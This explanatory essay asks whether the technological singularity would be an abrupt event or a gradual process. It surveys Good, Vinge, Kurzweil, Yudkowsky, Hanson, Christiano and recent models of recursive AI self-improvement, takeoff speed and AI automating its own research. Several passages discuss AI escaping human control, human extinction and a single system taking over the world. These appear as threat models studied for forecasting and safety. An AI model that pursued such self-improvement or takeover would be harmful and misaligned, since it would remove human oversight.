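# Is the singularity an event or a gradual process, and why is technology so often expected to save the world?

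## What does "the singularity" mean, and what would make it an event rather than a process?

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a proposed point or period at which technological change, usually because of machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. People who use the word disagree about whether it means a point or a period. Some expect history to change abruptly with the first machine more intelligent than any human. Others expect a long acceleration with no single decisive moment. Still others doubt the whole idea and expect artificial intelligence (AI) to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because most of the economy uses it and it prompts further inventions.

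In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and that it was part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Whether he is right depends on what "the singularity" means, and people have used the term for several different claims. These are easiest to tell apart in chronological order.

### The history of the word

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann*, about his friend, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the "ever accelerating progress of technology" seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. Later authors often attribute the phrase to von Neumann, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation. The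 summary doesn't mention thinking machines. The sentence just before it records von Neumann's fear that people might lose their curiosity about science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who made the term famous, also wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, not thinking machines.

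In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Writers now use the phrase for a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems improve it faster. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought somebody would probably build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument doesn't specify how long each round of redesign would take.

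Vinge gave a reason to expect the rounds to be short. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection can test changes on living bodies, while people can test changes in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He named four ways this could happen: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. When the singularity came, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and the change might take no longer than the blink of an eye. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. But even this abrupt singularity would follow a long period of change. Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly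 high-level jobs beforehand, and he thought radical ideas, which had once taken decades to become commonplace, already took only about eighteen months.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats the singularity as a process rather than an event. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines it as "a future period" of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. By his models, the pace at which inventors replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Yet he insists that the growth rates remain finite and that the curve contains "no discontinuity, no rupture". In his view, it would look like a break only to people who have not merged their minds with machines.

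Kurzweil expects that by 2029 computers will pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. In questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he puts the singularity in 2045, when he expects newly built machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument, traces 2045 largely to an extrapolation of trends in computer hardware, combined with a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt human society. So 2045 is the year the curve reaches a level Kurzweil chose, and the curve itself doesn't change at that point.

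Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps roughly the same dates. On the radio programme Science Friday, he recalled that in 1999 he had already forecast 2029 both for passing the Turing test and for machines that can do anything a human can. The publisher's summary of the book says that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. It calls this the singularity, a different measure from the billionfold total of 2005. *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review in Nautilus, reports a slightly looser date, "some time in the 2040s". A review on the legal site JD Supra quotes a passage from the book about a "sudden explosion of knowledge" soon after AI matches the best human experts, years before the singularity itself.

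### Three schools, and where they collide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about self-improving AI for decades, sorted these usages into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a moderate "core claim" and a "strong claim", and whether the singularity is an event depends a good deal on which claim is meant.

Kurzweil's school of accelerating change describes the singularity as a process. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

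Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole that no light escapes. Its core claim is that minds cleverer than ours will make a future different in kind from any that better gadgets could produce. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting a mind requires being at least as clever as it is. This makes the singularity an event, because the boundary falls when the first such mind appears, even if the technology developed gradually. That conclusion assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale. A system that outdoes every mathematician but can't manage a shop has crossed the boundary in one respect and not in another, so the crossing is spread over time.

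Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn produce more intelligence. This loop could run slowly, so the core claim is compatible with a gradual process. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. In his account, this happens at the speed of transistors rather than neurons and continues until the machines reach physical limits. He called this "FOOM", and it would be an event by almost anyone's standard.

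Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky showed this with a forecaster who predicts the world of 2099 by extending today's trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the explosion, after which progress should run much faster than the old trend. He did not spell out that the event horizon and the explosion also conflict with each other. If nothing about the future after superhuman minds is predictable, a rapid climb to physical limits isn't predictable either.

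Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect machines to redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle. Kurzweil thinks this cycle will keep the existing curve of technological progress going once the pace becomes too much for human brains, while Yudkowsky thinks it will bend the curve sharply upward. Their disagreement is quantitative, so definitions can't settle it.

Other definitions include less. Yudkowsky mentions an old one from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, who defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He objected that this names a point on a curve without giving any reason to care about it. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) concluded that the careful accounts have acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity in common. Kurzweil's denial of any discontinuity need not conflict with this,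 because he was denying a jump in a graph, whereas Eden means a turning point in human history. From here on, discontinuity has the narrower sense of a jump in some measure that is far larger than its earlier trend would predict, often stated in years of progress made at once.

The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts both the acceleration and the superintelligence but sees no turning point. He argues that the step to superintelligence need not matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity.

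### Reaching infinity and losing sight

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no finite value. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. If x is the number of years left before some date, then y is 0.1 with ten years left, 1 with one year left, and 365 with one day left. This is a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. Exponential growth has no such date, since a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous within a century but always remains finite. Some equations for self-improving machines produce a finite-time singularity, and others produce exponential growth.

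The popular meaning of "singularity", a point past which prediction fails, comes from the black hole and concerns what people can know. It neither implies nor follows from the mathematical meaning, in which a quantity approaches infinity as a particular date nears. Anyone who trusts a formula like 1/x can calculate that date and the quantity's value on every day before it, though the formula must break down on the date itself because no real quantity of computers or goods becomes infinite. Kurzweil's curve, by contrast, always stays finite, yet what lies beyond it is hard to predict.

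Foresight can fail even where nothing is growing. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. That is true, but a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still predict who will probably win, so the strong claim looks too strong. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated this in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, starting from the analogy that a future mind would be to a human as a human is to an insect. Kurzweil replies that physicists have learned a lot about black holes without visiting one.

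Vinge's best argument on the other side is that a mind of a higher kind differs from a human-like mind that merely runs fast. A dog's mind, sped up to do a thousand years of thinking, might still not produce one human insight. If the gap between humans and a higher mind is similar, people may be able to make only general forecasts, such as "it will win." Vinge made several himself, including that such minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows.

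A singularity therefore need not be a black swan, Nassim Taleb's term for an event that is unforeseen, has very large effects and is explained as predictable only afterwards. People have been forecasting a singularity since at least 1959. They may still fail to foresee what comes after it, or the day it happens, which Vinge thought might surprise even the researchers involved.

### Four questions inside one word

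AI safety researchers no longer use the word "singularity" much, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on the field. They talk instead about "takeoff", the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A "hard" takeoff is quick and sudden and a "soft" one is gradual, though these labels also combine several questions.

One criterion is speed, meaning how many hours, months or decades the transition takes. Another is continuity, meaning whether progress follows its earlier trend or jumps. Change can be fast without a jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicts what he calls a slow takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion very likely. He expects progress to accelerate smoothly until change is extremely fast. A jump also does not require a feedback loop. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by human engineers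 may produce large enough leaps before any machine begins to improve itself.

Another question is where the change would happen. In a long debate, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky expected it to come from one system improving itself, and Hanson from a gradual process spread over many systems. The last question is what would change. A claim about what machines can do is different from a claim about diffusion, the spread of an invention into ordinary use, with the changes in skills, organisation and law that this requires.

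Suppose that at the start of 2031 the best AI systems can complete, without help, a job that takes a skilled person one day. The length of job they can complete then doubles every two months. This rate never increases, and anyone could have extrapolated the trend after the first six months. Five companies in three countries stay within a few months of one another. After two years and twelve doublings, the systems can finish jobs of 4,096 working days, about sixteen years of work for one person, and they outperform the best specialists at any desk work.

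Meanwhile, a drug trial still has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, the law still requires a doctor's signature, and most firms reorganise only when a generation of managers retires, around 2060. Each of these is a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. This takeoff is fast, continuous and spread over many places, and the social change that follows it takes thirty years.

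In a variant of this scenario, a single laboratory finds a new training method one night in March 2031, and by morning its system has gone from doing one-day jobs to doing sixteen-year jobs. That is a discontinuity of about two years of progress, confined to one laboratory. The hospitals and the law could still change on the same timetable as before.

An engineer would call either version an event, while a patient waiting for the new drug would call either one a process. The timescale also matters. Two years is too short to see on Kurzweil's charts, which begin with the origin of life, but a parliament that needs three years to pass a law could not respond to a two-year change before it ended. Eden notes that accounts of the singularity put its duration at anywhere from a few hours to several decades. A usable test is whether the change is over before the people it affects can respond to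 it. The answer depends on who those people are and what they have to do, so the claim that the singularity "is an event" is incomplete unless it specifies both.

### How the hope of rescue became attached

The hope that an ultraintelligent machine will save the world is as old as the idea of building one. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) foresaw people handing over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines and giving up work. In his famous 1965 paper, he wrote that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and called it a *deus ex machina*, the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot. The reasoning is that because intelligence has solved many problems, far more of it should solve the rest. Kurzweil expects an end to pollution and poverty, along with much longer lives. Such expectations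 make the singularity look like a technological fix, the use of an invention to solve a social problem without changing people's behaviour or institutions, and even like a panacea, a single remedy for many unrelated problems. Critics see a resemblance to millenarianism, the belief that the present order will soon end and a perfected one replace it.

Expecting fast machines to save the world assumes that they will act for humanity's benefit and that invention can solve the world's problems. Good himself recognized that the first assumption might fail, writing in 1959 that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". Kurzweil calls technology a double-edged sword and his new epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian". Vinge most completely separated belief in a singularity from belief that technology will save the world. He counted the physical extinction of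 humanity among the possible results of a singularity, and he thought that if hardware stopped improving and no singularity came, people would probably see the result as a golden age.

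## Why might the change come abruptly?

The case for an abrupt change rests mainly on feedback, with better machines designing still better ones. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. But each improvement might be harder than the one before, and progress could become very slow.

### From one loop to three

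In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much smarter a system becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and sketched three possible answers.

If returns fall steeply, the process stalls. Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance, so the machine adds less and less to its ability, and soon almost nothing. Engineers could then build millions of copies of John von Neumann and get only slightly more science from them than from one. With middling returns, AI becomes one more source of economic growth. Yudkowsky roughly ascribes this view to Hanson, who has predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. That would be unprecedented, but people would have some chance to react. With high returns, the machine's ability climbs far faster than anything in economic history.

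Yudkowsky argues that agriculture, science and computers all produced gains that led to further gains, but people could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to get more and faster processors and better algorithms, so he expects its abilities to grow much faster than ours have.

He mostly wrote about a single loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report for the research group Forethought, distinguished three. In the software loop, AI designs better training algorithms, data and ways of running models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, so that the same factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them.

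The loops differ greatly in how long one cycle takes. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making enough chips to matter takes many months. Building a chip factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI companies to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and the companies have direct access to records of how their own staff do it.

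Their estimates of whether each loop would accelerate are in the reverse order. Setting aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, they give the software loop by itself about a 50% chance of speeding up over time once AI does all the work. The chance rises to about 75% with chip technology added, and to about 90% with chip production as well. The last figure is high because robots that can build robots double their output whenever their number doubles, and any improvement in the robots raises output further. On these estimates, some kind of acceleration is very likely eventually, but the sudden kind, driven by software alone, has about an even chance.

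### A model with one number

Most of this debate depends on a number researchers call r, which is how many times the level of the software doubles each time total research doubles. In the simplest model, the software does the research itself, at a rate proportional to its level. If S is the level of the software and R is all the research done so far, then S = R^r and dR/dt = cS, where c is a constant that sets the starting speed.

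Suppose the first doubling of the software takes six months. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research, because the easier ideas have already been found, but the software now works twice as fast. At r = 1, the second doubling needs twice as much research, done at twice the speed, so it also takes six months. At r = 2, it needs only 1.41 times as much research, so it takes about 4.2 months. For a given r, the time per doubling keeps shrinking or growing by the same factor.

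| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to become about 1,000 times better | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 87 months | 27 years | Doublings keep lengthening |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | Exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months | Infinite after about 55 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 19.8 months | Infinite after about 20.5 months |

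The bottom two rows contain a finite-time singularity. Each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never adds up to more than 1.

None of these curves contains a jump, but one can still appear in an observer's records. At r = 2, the software is four times as good as at the start after about ten months, about a hundred times as good two months before the model reaches infinity, and nearly 400,000 times as good one day before. An observer who timed the first doubling and assumed the same doubling time would continue would expect software ten times as good by month 20, when the model gives about 1,800 times. An observer who checked once a year would find a sixfold improvement at the first check, and the model would reach infinity before the second.

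### What the model leaves out

Nobody expects real software to become infinitely good. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats the infinity as a sign that something the model omits must take over before that date. He suggests that the missing factor is the time each round of improvement takes. The equations above let software get better at research continuously, but in practice a system designs a successor and then has to wait for it to train. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

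Ord proves that if the generation time has any fixed minimum, growth can't reach infinity by a definite date, however large each improvement is. Only finitely many generations fit before the date, and each adds a finite amount. To reach infinity by then, the generation time must shrink towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. If digital researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can shrink so far. In the r = 2 example, a three-month training run would leave room for only six full generations.

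Growth can still be extraordinarily fast. A rule that produces a finite-time singularity in continuous time can produce doubly exponential growth in fixed steps, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred equations with this kind of growth because he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

Computing power is a second omission. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and better software doesn't produce more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) gives the fullest review of this problem. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The limited data they cite suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest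 training runs. No one knows whether they have to, because small experiments sometimes predict what happens at much larger scales but may at other times reveal little.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how this turns an acceleration into a "growth spurt". Suppose the cost of training a model divides equally between two processes, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Even if that one became free, the total cost would only halve, and further savings would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI could improve them quickly while making slow progress at messier work. The explosion would then be real but hard to notice outside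 the laboratories.

### Chimpanzees and uranium

A separate argument is that AI could advance abruptly by crossing a threshold, even without an accelerating loop. Humans and chimpanzees share a recent ancestor and have similar brains, though the human brain is roughly three times as large. Yet humans have reached the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks for catching termites. If a modest difference in brains can produce such a large difference in achievement, one ordinary upgrade might take AI across a similar threshold.

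Yudkowsky uses human evolution more cautiously. He points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not hit steeply diminishing returns. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even taken at face value, it is evidence against progress petering out but doesn't establish that there is a threshold.

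Christiano replies to the chimpanzee comparison that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness at every step. Another reply is that the human brain didn't change the world by itself. People with brains like ours, but without the accumulated knowledge of earlier generations, lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a city. This delay weakens the comparison as evidence for an abrupt change. It is less reassuring about AI, because a language model acquires much of that knowledge in training and would not have to wait for it.

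The other well-known comparison is with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in such a pile grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Several times, Fermi's team drew out a rod that absorbed neutrons, and the neutron level rose and then settled. When they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. k was only 1.0006, so a small change in the position of one rod had turned a reaction that levelled off into one that kept growing.

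Yudkowsky tells this story in detail but says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The most important difference here is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, while uranium doesn't get harder to split during a short reaction. So whatever corresponds to k in AI research could start above 1 and then fall below it. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, and nobody understands intelligence that well.

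But the importance of delay in the pile does carry over. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the whole process moved at the pace of these late neutrons. If immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an intelligence explosion that has to wait for chip factories would be slower than one that runs on software. Yudkowsky borrows the physicists' term "prompt critical" for an AI that can improve itself without waiting.

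*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the growing difficulty of research in its version of k. In that model, improvements compound when feedback is stronger than the rate at which progress gets harder, which can happen at any level of ability. Crossing this threshold might not look like an event at the time, because a system can pass it before its progress speeds up noticeably. Progress can also be fast without any crossing, for instance when companies buy more chips.

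### Thorstad's case for a fizzle

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the whole argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is a strong claim that needs strong evidence, which its supporters have not supplied. He also gives reasons to expect otherwise: good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, hardware will meet physical and economic limits, and exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess.

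Estimates of r already reflect the growing difficulty of finding ideas, because researchers base them on the historical record, in which ideas were getting harder to find. The question is whether a workforce of AI systems would grow quickly enough to compensate. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with full automation, even today's improvements in efficiency would enlarge the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

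The point about chess depends on the scale. A fixed gain in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Neither scale is the correct measure of intelligence, so it is hard for either side to win the argument using chess ratings or odds.

An explosion would eventually reach a limit, but it's uncertain how far away that limit is, and progress could be enormous before then. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could have the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 10^13 before it met a physical limit. If the recent relationship between computing power and ability held, that would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

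Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues cite modelling in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the drag from tasks that resist automation, but they report having no data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow progress. His demand for strong evidence is also fair, because every estimate of r comes from a period when people did the research and computing power was growing fast. Applying those estimates to a time when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips is a guess, though a reasonable one.

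### What the measurements show

Published estimates of r cluster just above the critical value of 1, with wide margins of error. Davidson and colleagues report a best guess of 1.2 for software and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either fizzle out quickly or accelerate explosively. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at such levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

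That result is sensitive to its starting point. In the simple model above, where the first doubling takes six months, the pace rises tenfold after about 19 months if r is 1.9 but after about 50 months if r is 1.2. The lower estimate gives a year and a half only if automation already makes progress much faster on the first day. It may well, since Chan and colleagues think the chips of a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But that initial boost is a separate assumption from r and rests on separate evidence.

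The share of research that AI already does is easier to observe, though mostly through the companies' own figures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code on laptops in 2021, like staff at any other technology firm, but by May 2026 AI was writing over 80% of the code the company approved. A broader Anthropic index, which Chan and colleagues also cite, tracks the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

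Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the index, so any bias in their judgement would carry over into the index. AI's share of the work also doesn't measure the rate of progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of about a third. OpenAI's figures don't measure the rate of progress either. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. That shows heavy use, which may or may not mean more discoveries.

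METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tested AI's capacity for discovery more directly. It used a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though it called this figure very uncertain. Six AI models then started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. The test was hard because people had already found the easy gains, but this also makes it informative, since an intelligence explosion would have to continue after those gains were gone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to robots that can help in an orchard but pick only the low-hanging fruit.

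Chan and colleagues list cases in which AI found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety and in which AI wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But they note that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, failed some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff could finish in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to check whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that each extra point must raise a company's research output by about 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. To roughly estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported in a survey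 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no effect on productivity, a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% a point, which is below the 15% needed.

On this estimate, the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return below 9%. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and if the return has been rising, the latest points could be worth considerably more. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

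Opinion is similarly divided. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In a survey published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. Clark has estimated a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI might be able to build its successor but take as long as people do.

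The best-known forecast of an abrupt change is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a leading company automates its own research during 2027 and has superhuman AI by about the end of that year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the same project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The words "After All" suggest that the forecasters had doubted the date in the meantime. Such a scenario depends on the same uncertain quantities as the models, but adds specific dates.

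The companies have better evidence, or could gather it. Nobody outside them knows how the companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for AI labour. They also have almost no direct evidence on how much additional research a more capable model produces, which is what their 15% threshold measures. They suggest that a company could run a randomised trial, giving some research teams a better model than others and comparing what they achieve.

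## Why might AI progress be continuous, and would that make it slow?

Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano both expect machines to speed up progress enormously, but doubt that the change will come as a jump. Hanson thinks new abilities come from too many people and firms for any one project to get far ahead of the rest. Christiano thinks somebody always builds a weaker version of a powerful system first, and that the weaker version already changes a great deal.

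### The company that kept its tools to itself

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. The firm keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each better tool to improve the rest, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

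Hanson's example of someone who came close to trying this was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a team that did so for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His head start in self-improving tools did not let him overtake the world. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

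Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead. The leader's margin grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when early wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when information leaks, when rivals share standards, and when firms buy from one another, since the winner's suppliers then gain too. He argued that farming and industry spread their gains much more evenly than the earliest life did, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

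Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools got better while the brains using them stayed the same, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the improving. Hanson answered that this theory was new and untested. It seemed to imply that the arrival of humans raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but he thought the three increases were similar in size.

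In *Two draft papers*, an email discussion from 2006, Hanson pointed out that people share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with anyone else. Yet one person innovates so slowly, compared with the whole economy, that most innovation still comes from ideas that pass between people. A lone AI would therefore need an enormous advantage in internal sharing to compete with the economy. This argument works well for a single machine in a basement, but less well for a company that can run the equivalent of millions of researchers, as Chan and colleagues think a leading one could, because that company has a large community of its own to share ideas.

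Hanson has not changed his mind much. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he put the probability of the sudden scenario at well under 1%. It requires an advance that comes in one large lump, improves abilities broadly and stays secret inside one project for a long time, and he considers each rare. Large language models fit this picture only partly. One expensive training run now yields a system useful for hundreds of different jobs, which makes these models lumpier and broader than most software.

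In *Foom Update*, Hanson took some comfort from the fact that the large models of the time did "basically zero" self-improvement and that the best was not much better than the second or third. The first observation is out of date, now that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic. The second still looked right in July 2025, when, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google and OpenAI each announced a system that solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

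None of this means Hanson expects slow change. During the debate he guessed that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a week and a month, which is faster than the range Yudkowsky later attributed to him.

### A worse version comes first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, started from the common observation that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. He inferred that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a very powerful one, which will be worth a great deal of money. If a laboratory could raise enough money to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have raised half as much to train one that would radically transform it, and profited in the meantime. The final system would arrive in a world that its predecessors had already greatly changed, and its owners would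 face rivals with systems almost as powerful.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this essay almost line by line, and Christiano added an argument about the moment when AI overtakes human researchers. People already improve AI systems at some rate. If AI's own contribution grows from almost nothing, the field will be moving at roughly twice its old pace when that contribution matches theirs. The next doubling of ability might then take a year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Christiano saw no reason why AI would overtake human researchers only once it was doubling its ability every ten seconds. This is the same feedback loop that drives an intelligence explosion, but it starts slowly.

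He allowed one exception. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or for some reason couldn't, and then one day started using it.

### How fast is slow?

Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts quotes a companion version, in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.

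Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, in eight years at 9%, in four years at about 19%, and in one year at 100%. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano found that the world economy had recently grown 3% to 4% in most years and 5.5% in 2006–2007. His "slow" takeoff therefore requires the world economy to grow more than three times as fast as in that boom, for four years running. It has never come close to that. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. He would call most of Christiano's slow takeoffs moderate.

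A slow takeoff could also look sudden to people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that AI output triples every year. The table shows the result with people's output held at 100.

| Year | People's output | AI's output | Total | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
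| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
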